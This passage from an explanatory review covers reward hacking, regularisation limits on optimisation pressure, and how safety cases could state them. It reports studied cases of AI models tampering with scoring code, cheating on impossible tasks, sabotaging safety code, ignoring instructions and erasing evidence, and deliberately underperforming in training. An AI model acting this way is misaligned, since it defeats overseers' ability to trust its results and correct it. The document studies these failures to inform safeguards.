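Occupancy measures have no simple formula, so the method trains a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's and uses its output to estimate the density ratios. The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of those estimates. Relying on the guarantee may also prevent useful optimisation. For any correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero.

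#### Optimising for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. In the same units, with G for the proxy gain, they show that the worst case is:

true gain = r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

The true reward is r times the proxy plus a part uncorrelated with it. The share of the policy change that raised the proxy can't also lower the uncorrelated part, which is why G² is subtracted from χ². With r = 0.9, χ² = 9 and G = 2, the guaranteed gain is 0.83 instead of 0.77. With r = 0.5 it is −0.94 instead of −1.2, which still doesn't rule out a loss.

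In five environments, the method had better worst-case returns than the earlier chi-squared method. Its average return was also higher and varied less across a wide range of correlations. The method was trained to improve the worst case, so the averages are stronger evidence. The developer still has to choose r and estimate the density ratios, and Liu and colleagues find that robustness depends heavily on the accuracy of those estimates. A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It is less general, but developers can see which features the worst-case reward would penalise.

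### Chi-squared penalties for language models

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) obtains a chi-squared penalty for language models by changing one line of DPO. DPO treats τ times the logarithm of the density ratio as the reward. The modified method, χPO, uses τ times the sum of the density ratio and its logarithm.

With a chi-squared penalty and rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy makes no response more than about 1 + R/τ times as likely as the reference policy does, up to a constant factor. With a KL penalty alone, the limit is exp(R/τ). For R = 1 and τ = 0.05, these come to about 21 and 485 million. A chi-squared penalty therefore limits how much more likely any response can become, much as a quantiliser does.

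In one of the paper's examples, an ordinary answer is worth 0.5, and the reference policy gives it half the time. Two rare answers each have a reference probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data. One rare answer is worth 1, and the other is worth 0, as are all remaining answers. The data may well include neither rare answer, so the fitted reward may swap their values. If it does, with n = 10,000 and τ = 0.05, the KL-regularised policy gives the worthless rare answer 69% of the time, and the χPO policy gives it about 0.05% of the time.

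The comparison somewhat overstates χPO's advantage, since τ means different things in the two methods. Raising τ to 0.1 lowers the KL-regularised policy's figure to 1.5%. But Huang and colleagues construct a harder problem in which no value of τ works well for DPO.

With a suitable τ, χPO is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy whose good answers are reasonably common in the reference policy. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but it contains a factor of exp(2R), about 22,000 when R = 5, which the paper traces to the Bradley–Terry model. The best τ also depends on quantities the developer doesn't know.

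In a summarisation test with a 1-billion-parameter model, χPO and DPO performed about equally in a standard setup, with win rates of 56.5% and 55.8% after one pass through the data. After four passes, χPO had fallen to 48.0% and DPO to 38.0%. With a penalty one tenth as strong, χPO stayed above 50%, while DPO dropped to 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four. So χPO mainly helps when developers train for too long or set the penalty too low.

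#### Drawing more samples safely

A chi-squared penalty can also replace best-of-n without training. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can guarantee regret below √C · ε / 4, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error and C is the coverage number. Best-of-n generally can't reach this rate even with the best choice of n, because n controls both how many good answers the sample contains and how heavily the choice among them relies on the reward model.

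Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, separates these two roles:

1. Draw n responses and use their scores to calculate a cut-off λ.
2. Go through the responses and accept each with a probability proportional to its score minus λ, or zero if the score is below λ.
3. Return the first accepted response.

A penalty weight β sets how selective the method is, and n only has to be large enough. Leaving out constants, the regret is at most:

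√C · ε + β · C + ε²/β

With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, as in the earlier best-of-n example, the best β gives a bound of about 0.09. The lowest bound for best-of-n is 0.19, at an n of around 160. With more samples, the best-of-n bound rises, whereas the bound for inference-time pessimism stays the same. Simulating the KL-regularised policy in the same way could take a number of samples exponential in 1/β.

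Huang and colleagues compared the methods on mathematics and chemistry questions with up to 8,192 samples. On grade-school mathematics with the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered the base model's accuracy by 5.6%, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy slightly more than the new method did, by 13.1% compared with 12.4%. The new method had the higher average in 8 of 12 combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were within the margin of error, and its β was the best one for each combination, which gave it an advantage. Huang and colleagues suspect best-of-n did well because these answers are either right or wrong, a case where their theory predicts that best-of-n is close to optimal.

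### When the reference policy is an imitation

All these limits measure distance from a policy that developers trust. In practice, developers often have only a model that imitates the behaviour they trust, such as one trained to predict what people write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that a KL penalty for departing from such a model may not stop a policy from doing things the imitated person would never do.

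If she would never do something, any policy that sometimes does it has an infinite KL divergence from hers, so every finite KL budget excludes that policy. But an imitator that learns by Bayes' rule can't be certain that she would never do it. After a million decisions in which she never did, a simple Bayesian estimate still puts the chance at about one in a million. A budget of 6.9 nats then allows the behaviour up to 55% of the time, as in the opening example. In a situation the imitator has never seen her face, it has even less evidence to rule things out. A cap on density ratios limits the behaviour more tightly, but it still allows a small positive probability where hers is zero.

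The paper expresses the resulting rule as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". It proposes a stricter rule, "Don't do anything I might never do", based on a pessimistic imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed in 2022. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the person assigns to it.

For example, one plausible model might give two actions probabilities of 60% and 40%, and another might give them 30% and 70%. The pessimistic imitator uses the lower probability for each action, 30% and 40%, and asks the person for help the remaining 30% of the time. If any plausible model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes it. The paper proves that, when the imitator includes enough models, a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the person.

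With this protection, the system may have to ask for help. When the plausible models disagree completely, the pessimistic imitator gives every action zero probability, so no policy satisfies any finite KL limit. The system may always need some human oversight. The paper still recommends this kind of regularisation whenever developers have only an approximation of the policy they trust.

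## How hard do real systems push, and will that last?

The limits in the previous section help only if developers apply them. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty, and some others set its weight too low to guarantee anything. Trained policies often stay fairly close to their starting point anyway, but frontier models have often cheated on some tests.

### Which training recipes keep the KL penalty

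Reasoning models usually learn from verifiable rewards, which depend on whether a response passes an automatic check. For a maths problem, the check might compare the response's final answer with the known answer. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Its original objective includes a KL penalty.

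*DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits the penalty. Its developers argued that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point. *Magistral* (2025) reports that under GRPO the policy "diverges substantially regardless" of the penalty, and Mistral's developers didn't think the penalty justified the compute needed to run a copy of the reference model. The developers of *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and maths problems, dropped the penalty because two GPUs didn't have enough memory for both models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, calls removing the penalty "a common practice" and reports that doing so caused no over-optimisation.

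Most of these reasons concern performance and cost. DAPO's developers do have less reason to worry about reward hacking, since they replaced the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer. But Wang and colleagues point out that such a rule ignores the steps leading to the answer, so it can't distinguish a sound derivation from a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

Other developers have kept the penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce an early reasoning model, lists successful recipes with and without it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the penalty by subject, with little or none for mathematics. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty and that a weight of only 0.0001 prevented this. In *APO*'s (2025) experiments, a model without the penalty learned to reason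 faster but did worse on general benchmarks. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty is still standard when the reward is a model of human preferences.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty during long training runs but periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained one. Without these resets, the penalty comes to dominate and learning slows. After each reset, though, the penalty measures distance from the recent copy rather than from the original model.

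A small KL penalty weight can steady training without giving any useful guarantee. The earlier formula for the KL-regularised optimum caps density ratios at exp(R/τ), where R is the range of the reward and τ is the penalty weight. With a pass-or-fail reward and a weight of 0.1, the cap is about 22,000. *Euston* (2026), a project to stop a model from agreeing with false mathematical claims, used a weight of 0.001, which raises the cap to about 10^434. Its developers chose this value to let the model move freely, so they tested the model's general abilities afterwards.

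Larger weights don't always help either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model against an AI judge with five penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking in all five policies. Gao and colleagues likewise found in 2022 that the penalty brought no measurable gain in gold reward.

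Recipes without a KL penalty usually still clip their updates. Clipping compares the current policy with the one that generated the latest batch of responses. In DAPO, once a token (a word or part of a word) is 1.28 times as likely as when the batch was sampled, making it more likely no longer improves the objective. The comparison starts afresh with every batch, so clipping limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move. If a token's probability rose by a factor of 1.28 with each batch, it could go from one in a million to 50% in 54 batches.

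### How far training moves a policy

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) explains why a policy might stay close to its starting point without a penalty. Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the reference policy passes with probability q. Among all policies that always pass, the closest in KL divergence is the one that samples from the reference policy and discards the failures. Every passing response becomes 1/q times as likely, so the divergence is log(1/q). That is 0.7 nats if the reference policy passes half the time, 4.6 nats if it passes 1% of the time, and 13.8 nats if it passes once in a million attempts.

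They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that policy-gradient training converges to the closest policy of this kind that the network can represent. The intuition is that this training reweights samples from the current policy, whereas supervised fine-tuning imitates examples from elsewhere, which may be far from anything the model would have written.

To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO without a KL penalty. When both methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better than fine-tuning did. On the science questions, it also moved the model less. A simpler method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, which suggests that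 the advantage comes from using the model's own samples. They don't know whether the pattern holds at frontier scale.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found smaller shifts and less forgetting with GRPO. But across its models and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger shift didn't always mean more forgetting.

These results are weaker evidence about safety than they look. The divergence that best predicted forgetting in *RL's Razor* averages over the reference policy's outputs, whereas the guarantees average over the new policy's outputs. The earlier example policy, which gives an answer 1% of the time that the reference policy gives one time in a billion, has a divergence of about 0.15 nats in the direction the guarantees use but only 0.01 nats in the other. Even if it gave that answer 55% of the time, the divergence in the other direction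 would be only 0.8 nats. A model could therefore keep nearly all its old abilities while learning a harmful behaviour.

#### Small changes per token, large changes per response

In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared models' next-token probabilities before and after reinforcement learning, on responses written by the trained models. The probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions with DAPO, and at more than 98% with SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

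The few changed positions had a large effect on performance. When the team replaced a small fraction of the original model's tokens with the trained model's choices as it wrote, performance rose towards the trained model's level. A similarly small number of replacements in the trained model's output, using the original model's choices, removed the gains. DAPO also changed some tokens that the original model had been confident about.

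*Rebellious Student* (2026) likewise found that GRPO left most positions nearly unchanged on 30 hard maths prompts, but a different training method changed far more of them. Reinforcement learning from automatic checks therefore does not always keep a model close to its starting point.

Whether a policy counts as "close" to or "far" from its reference also depends on whether the divergence is measured per token or per response. Suppose a response has 10,000 tokens, and training shifts the policy by an average of 0.1 nats at 2% of them. The average is 0.002 nats per token, but the total is 20 nats for the whole response. That is more than enough for the policy to always give a response that the reference policy would give one time in a million. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports a divergence that grew from 0.013 to 0.084 in a successful run on school mathematics. Training software commonly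 reports averages per token. If these figures are per-token averages, the policy ended about 17 nats from its starting point over a 200-token answer.

#### Training compared with sampling

We can also judge the strength of training by how many samples from the original model would do as well. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, gives figures for a model trained on office-style tasks. Before training, a single attempt passed 73.3% of the time, and at least one of 32 attempts passed on 90.7% of prompts. After training, a single attempt passed 89.3% of the time, which is roughly what the original model would achieve with 32 samples and a perfect checker to choose among them.

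Best-of-32 has a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats, which sounds mild. But the share of prompts on which all 32 attempts failed also fell, from 9.3% to 1.9%, so training made some rare successes much more common. (The figures come from training batches, and the mix of long and short tasks in those batches can shift.)

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for image generation. It compares one image from the trained model with the best of 16 from the original model, as picked by an AI model. The trained model came out 16.7 percentage points ahead when judged by the code that had supplied its training reward. Part of this gap arose because the reward code rejected more of the original model's correct images. Among images that people had labelled correct, it passed 85.6% of those from the trained model but only 61.8% of those from best-of-16. Training apparently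 made the model's images more accurate, but also taught it to make images that the reward code was more likely to pass.

### Stacking training, prompts and sampling

A finished product often optimises the same score more than once. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes three ways to optimise a score. Training changes a model's weights, selection picks among its samples, and prompt optimisation rewrites the instructions, examples or stored notes the model reads. The paper presents a framework and a small numerical model, with no new experiments on language models, but its account of systems that combine these methods is relevant to any guarantee that covers only one stage.

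Some invented numbers show how density ratios multiply. Suppose a harmful response scores above everything else, and each stage makes it more likely:

| Stage | Increase | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | 1 in a million |
| Training | 100 times | 1 in 10,000 |
| Optimised prompt | 10 times | 1 in 1,000 |
| Best-of-100 | 95 times | 9.5% |

Best-of-100 can make a response at most 100 times as likely as it was under the trained and prompted model. Relative to the reference policy, however, the harmful response here has become 95,000 times as likely. A developer who tested best-of-100 on the reference policy would have seen the harmful response about once in 10,000 uses.

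KL budgets don't simply add up across stages either. One stage might raise a response's probability from one in a billion to 1%, which uses 0.15 nats, and the next might raise it from 1% to 50%, which uses 1.6 nats. The sum is under 1.8 nats, but the final policy is 9.7 nats from the original. As Wahi notes, KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Resetting the reference policy during training creates the same problem.

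Developers can also alternate selection and training, by training a model on its own best samples and then sampling again. If the model learned to reproduce best-of-100 exactly, a second round of best-of-100 would amount to best-of-10,000, and a third to best-of-1,000,000. Three rounds take 300 samples per prompt instead of a million, plus the compute for training. Best-of-n had some protection because finding rare responses by sampling alone takes so many samples, and alternating with training mostly removes that protection. Real training wouldn't copy the distribution perfectly, and responses too rare to appear in the first round would still be missing.

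The prompt stage is the hardest to bound. People can read a new instruction, but its length is a poor guide to how much it changes behaviour, so a limit on edits doesn't give a KL bound. Wahi describes a production case in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The system became no more precise at finding defects.

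Wahi's numerical model, which has five possible outputs, shows why a tight limit on distance from the reference policy may not help. True reward starts at 0.31. When the proxy overrates rare outputs, a tightly limited stand-in for prompt optimisation reaches a true reward of 0.60, while best-of-n peaks at 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10. When the proxy overrates a bad output that is already common, the limited method also fails, and its true reward drops to 0.04, because the limit only protects against errors far from the reference policy.

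### Reward hacking in frontier models

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, published some of the clearest rates of reward hacking in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It tested OpenAI's o3 on software and AI research tasks and looked for attempts to gain a high score by interfering with the scoring or finding stored answers. It found such attempts in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a smaller set of research engineering tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 made such an attempt in every run.

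METR suggests several explanations for the difference. The model could see the full scoring code on RE-Bench, the tasks may have been harder, and the software around the model was different. The true rates may be higher than reported, because METR's two detection methods each missed cases that the other caught.

METR then varied the instructions on one task, with 20 runs for each version. Telling the model not to cheat had almost no effect, and most runs still included a plan to cheat. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, the model planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be from about 50% to 85%, and the model may not have believed the story. When asked ten times whether one such plan followed the user's intention, the model answered "no" every time, so it did seem to recognise what it was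 doing.

The model received no reward in these evaluations, so it wasn't being optimised when it cheated. METR takes the cheating as evidence that training had rewarded similar behaviour and that the habit carried over. The cheating also limits how far the 2022 overoptimisation experiments apply, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

Anthropic researchers tested this kind of carry-over in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were exploitable. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in ways that training hadn't rewarded. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made it behave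 well in chats, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks. When the researchers changed the training prompts to present cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. So the harm depended on how the model interpreted the reward as well as on how hard it pursued the reward. Because the researchers told the model how to cheat and chose exploitable environments, the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in normal training.

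Newer models don't always cheat more. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates on tasks with no legitimate solution:

| Task and prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding, no added prompt | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding, told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible computer use, neutral prompt | 24.0% | 13.3% |
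| Impossible computer use, told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Instructions not to cheat reduced cheating much more in the newer model than in the older one, which cheated more often on the computer tasks with the instructions than without them. A model can only cheat or fail on these tasks, so the rates don't directly measure cheating in ordinary work and aren't comparable with METR's.

The measured rate of cheating can fall because a model cheats less or because developers detect less of its cheating. METR warns that if developers penalise the cheating they detect, a model may learn to cheat in ways they don't detect. It recommends repairing the scoring code instead, but the first repair doesn't always work. In the visual-reasoning project above, a model learned to leave its reasoning section empty. When the developers added a reward for length, the model added more empty sections.

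In 2026 METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents in use inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, an Anthropic agent in these tests exploited a loophole even though its instructions ruled out cheating and workarounds. An OpenAI agent ignored an instruction to use particular software and then erased the evidence. These incidents show that agents can violate explicit instructions, but they don't establish how often this happens.

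### Gradual or abrupt failure

A developer who relies on current measurements needs to know whether failure would come gradually as optimisation gets stronger. The cleanest test is to hold the objective fixed and vary only the optimiser.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt did this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They used flawed proxies in four settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose management and an Atari game. They varied the size of the agent's network, its training time, how finely it could choose actions and how accurately it could observe. More capable agents often gained more proxy reward and less true reward, and in some cases the change was abrupt. In the traffic setting, smaller networks let a self-driving car merge onto the motorway. Networks above a certain size learned to block the on-ramp, as in the earlier traffic example, and tests on the smaller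 ones would have given little warning of this.

Gao and colleagues found no such jump between their two sizes of language model, but perhaps neither size had crossed a threshold that mattered.

Comparisons between generations of frontier models are much harder to interpret. METR had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models, while Claude Mythos Preview cheated less than its predecessor. But developers change the rewards, training data and safeguards along with the model, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the optimiser's strength.

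#### When a rare behaviour takes over

Some failures look abrupt only because people plot them as percentages. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) includes a proof that, at the KL-regularised optimum, two responses with the same reward keep the same relative frequency however weak the penalty. Suppose that on a hard task the reference policy cheats successfully once in 1,000 attempts and solves the task honestly once in 10,000, and that the reward is 1 in both cases. Weakening the penalty then has this effect:

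| Penalty weight | Cheats | Honest solutions | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.07% | 99.2% |
| 0.2 | 12.8% | 1.3% | 86.0% |
| 0.1 | 87.3% | 8.7% | 4.0% |
| 0.05 | 90.9% | 9.1% | About 0% |

There is no threshold between weights of 0.5 and 0.1, where cheating seems to take off. A weight of τ makes each passing response exp(1/τ) times as common relative to failures, so the logarithm of the ratio of cheats to failures rises linearly with 1/τ. A developer who took enough samples to measure the rates of 0.1% and 0.7% could have predicted the other rates.

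On an easy task with 100 honest solutions for every cheat, cheating would stay below 1% at every weight. An average over mostly easy tasks can therefore look safe even when cheating is the dominant result on the hard ones. This may partly explain why METR found very different cheating rates on its two sets of tasks, though METR didn't test this explanation.

Actual training can change more abruptly than this formula implies. GRPO learns only from the responses it samples, and a prompt on which every response fails provides no signal. With 16 responses per prompt, a cheat that works once in 1,000 attempts appears in only 1.6% of groups. But when it appears as the only success, the original GRPO formula gives it a weight of 3.9, compared with 1 for each success when half the group succeeds. A cheat can therefore stay rare for a long time and then quickly become common.

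#### When a new ability is necessary

The traffic example seems different. If an agent can't yet work out a strategy or carry it out, a developer can't use the strategy's current rate to predict what will happen once it can. New permissions can also make a strategy possible, since an agent can't alter the scoring code without access to it. Wang and colleagues expect exploitation to progress with capability, from exploiting surface features such as length, to faking reasoning and manipulating the judge, and then to tampering with tests and tools. Their survey proposes this progression as a framework but doesn't measure it.

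To tell the two kinds of failure apart, a developer could keep the reward and tasks fixed, save many intermediate models during training, and take enough samples from each to measure rare cheating. If the logarithm of the ratio follows a steady line, the failure is probably gradual, and the line gives some basis for a forecast. If cheating is absent from very large samples and then appears soon after a model gains some skill or permission, the earlier rates could not have predicted it. The developer could also ask an earlier model to carry out the exploit. If it can do so when asked but almost never does otherwise, it has the ability but lacks the tendency, which further training on a flawed reward could supply.

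Developers also control several of the things that limit pressure today, including how long they train, how many samples they draw and what access they give agents. *Scaling Up RL* resets its reference policy so that training can continue for longer. Marklund and colleagues' theorems don't determine how much more pressure would turn a useful objective into a dangerous one, so each large increase calls for new measurements on the complete system.

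## What each assumption costs, and how a safety case could state it

If developers assume too strong an optimiser, no useful learned objective passes the safety test, and they have to abandon the product or ignore the test. Assuming too weak an optimiser lets the objective pass, but the guarantee lapses when somebody improves the system.

The earlier best-of-n example, where the bound on regret was 0.2 at 100 samples and 1 at 10,000, illustrates both mistakes. Suppose the developers can accept a regret of 0.3. If they require a guarantee for 10,000 samples, the reward model fails. If they require one only for 100, it passes, but the guarantee doesn't cover 1,000 samples, where the bound is 0.33. The bound stays below 0.3 for every n from 43 to 829, so developers who state that whole range can later go from 100 samples to 800 without a new argument.

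Developers discover that an assumption is too strong as soon as the objective fails, but an assumption that is too weak causes no trouble until the system changes. The engineer who makes that change, for example by raising the number of samples, may never have read the safety argument.

### The four assumptions compared

| Assumed optimiser | What developers must know about the reward error | What they must enforce | What they give up | What happens if the assumption is false |
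|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Its effect on every policy the system could follow | Nothing | Nearly all learned objectives, because almost none pass | A weaker optimiser may stop at a policy worse than the proxy's optimum |
| Bounded by a density ratio | The average hidden cost under the reference policy | A cap that covers training, prompts and sampling together | Gains that require rare answers to become common | The limit on harm rises in proportion to the ratio |
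| KL-regularised | The scale of rare, extreme errors | A KL budget for whole responses | Gains that require a larger move from the reference policy | Four times the budget doubles the possible error, and heavy-tailed errors remove the limit |
| In actual use | Nothing in advance, but tests need a trustworthy measure of quality | No changes without a new test | Upgrades that have not yet passed a test | The measurements give no bound for the changed system |

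The performance losses are hard to compare because researchers measured them in very different settings. For example, the early-stopping rule lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average in small environments, but nobody knows how much it would lose with a language model.

The KL row assumes that the policy stays within its KL budget and that the developers haven't underestimated the scale of rare errors. Developers can easily check the first assumption in a training log. They can't check the second there, so the guarantee can fail while every recorded number looks normal.

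### What safety cases require of their assumptions

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method from other industries. In its version, developers argue that the probability of a catastrophe is below some threshold, such as 0.1%, in a stated setting and over a stated period. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the argument to a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about development as well as deployment, which matters here because much of the optimisation happens in training, before deployment.

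Clymer and colleagues divide making a safety case into six steps. Developers define the system and the decision, list the unacceptable outcomes, and justify their assumptions about the deployment setting. They then split the system into parts, assess the risk from each part alone, and assess the risk from interactions between parts. One of the paper's sample assumptions is that companies with permission to fine-tune the model will follow the terms of service. This is close to an assumption about optimisation pressure, since a company that fine-tunes the model on a score adds pressure that the developer never tested.

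However, none of the six steps involves stating a level of optimisation. The framework comes closest in its treatment of control arguments, which are arguments that restrictions such as monitoring will stop a system from causing a catastrophe. These arguments assume that some models and users pursue their "best available strategy" for causing one. This assumes the worst about intentions, within the limits of what the models and users can do, but it doesn't specify how strongly training or sampling may optimise against a reward model.

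The framework has other requirements that would suit a pressure limit. Developers should show a margin of safety, meaning the system is well short of the dangerous ability. They should also account for later improvements in scaffolding, the software around a model, because testers probably won't find the best scaffolding. Auditors should keep checking whether the case still holds and revoke approval if new evidence invalidates it.

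*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for stronger guarantees than testing can provide. It defines guaranteed safe AI by three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification according to the model. The world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification, erring on the side of caution where possible.

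This definition doesn't specify a level of optimisation either. A proof about one fixed system may not need to, because it covers that system's behaviour however the developers trained it. But further training produces a different system, which needs a new proof unless the old one covers it too.

*Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) research agenda, doesn't specify a level of optimisation. It does explain why an objective may not be enough even if it is aligned in the sense that every reward-optimal policy is safe. A model might deliberately avoid giving its best answers in training so that training doesn't change its behaviour, which AISI calls exploration hacking. Training may then never reach an optimal policy, so a guarantee about perfect optimisers wouldn't apply to the model that developers get.

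The agenda also describes a problem that a limit on reward-seeking doesn't solve. Many programs can pass the same tests, and a misaligned model could choose one that scores no higher than a harmless program but leaves an opening for a later attack. AISI proposes testing whether KL-regularised training and methods that reward diversity can stop a model from exploiting this freedom.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

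OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November 2026. A detailed Japanese press account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it depends mainly on containment and monitoring. The account mentions no limit on optimisation pressure.

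OpenAI says its research setups can be larger than those it releases, and gives the example of 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A safety claim that covers only the released product would therefore leave out the strongest optimisation the company carries out.

### A sample claim

The illustrative claim below uses invented numbers. It concerns an assistant, trained on human preferences, that generates ten answers to each prompt and returns the one its reward model scores highest.

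> On prompts like those in the tests, at most 1 in 1,000 of the assistant's answers is seriously harmful, provided that training, prompts and sampling together make no answer more than 1,000 times as likely as it is under the reference model.

Developers collect 3 million answers from the reference model and find none that is seriously harmful, so they can be 95% confident that its rate of serious harm is at most 1 in a million. Because the density ratio is capped at 1,000, the finished assistant's rate is at most 1,000 times that limit, or 1 in 1,000, by the same argument as for the quantiliser.

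#### Measuring the total pressure

Both models assign a probability to any given text, so the developers can check each answer before the user sees it:

1. Calculate the answer's probability under the trained model, with the product's instructions and sampling settings.
2. Calculate its probability under the reference model, with only the user's prompt and the original settings.
3. Divide the first probability by the second.
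4. Multiply by the number of samples, here ten.

Suppose the natural logarithms of the two probabilities are −180.0 and −183.2. The trained model is about 24.5 times as likely to give the answer, and sampling raises the limit to 245, which is acceptable. For another answer, the logarithms are −151.0 and −157.4. The trained model is about 600 times as likely to give this answer, and sampling raises the limit to about 6,000, so the answer fails.

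When an answer fails, the product can return a fresh answer from the reference model. This raises any answer's probability by at most its probability under the reference model. With a cut-off of 999, no answer is therefore more than 1,000 times as likely as it is under the reference model.

If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the check has to include the reasoning too, because many chains of thought can lead to the same answer. Capping the ratio for the reasoning and answer together also caps it for the answer alone.

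Long answers are the main practical difficulty. In the earlier example of a 10,000-token response, small changes added up to 20 nats, a factor of about 485 million. The assistant would have to replace nearly every such answer and would lose most of the benefit of training. Developers could train more lightly or limit the claim to short answers.

#### A cheaper claim that expires sooner

The developers could also test the finished assistant. Finding no serious harm in 3,000 of its answers would support the same rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence. This takes a thousandth as many answers as testing the reference model, and it works even if training has moved the assistant far from the reference model. But the result applies only to the version they tested.

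| Change | Claim based on the cap | Claim based on testing the product |
|---|---|---|
| 100 samples instead of ten | Holds if step 4 now uses 100, though more answers will fail the check | Void: test the product again |
| A new training run or reward model, with the same reference model | Holds if the check stays in place | Void: test the product again |
| A stronger model as the new reference | Void: test the new reference model | Void: test the product again |
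| New tools or different kinds of user | Void: test the reference model on the new tasks | Void: test the product again |
| A customer draws 20 answers and keeps the one with the highest score | Void unless the check multiplies by a further 20 | Void: test the product with the customer's selection |

The cap still holds if the reward model is replaced, because the proof doesn't depend on what the reward model favours. Replacing the reference model invalidates the cap, because a density ratio measures only change from the reference model. A more capable reference model might already cheat or plan around restrictions, and a ratio of 1 would leave that behaviour just as common.

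The larger test requires fewer answers than repeated testing only after 1,000 updates to the product. It could become worthwhile sooner if each new test delays a release, or never if the reference model changes every few months. In either case, developers would also need to re-test how useful the assistant is, since a product that keeps returning the reference model's answers may be safe but no better than before.

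A margin of safety can keep the product test valid for longer. Developers who plan to use ten samples could also test the assistant with 100 and 1,000. Testing 3,000 prompts with 1,000 samples each requires 3 million answers, but reviewers have to judge only the 3,000 that the reward model selects. Since weaker selection can do worse than stronger selection, developers would also need to test several settings in between.

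The claim should also specify when tests will happen if nobody announces a change. Many companies already have rules for repeating safety tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reviews twelve AI companies' published policies, including commitments on how often to evaluate models and how fully to draw out their abilities. A developer could also require a new evaluation when the number of samples, the training run or the product's instructions change.

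### Can anyone verify such a limit?

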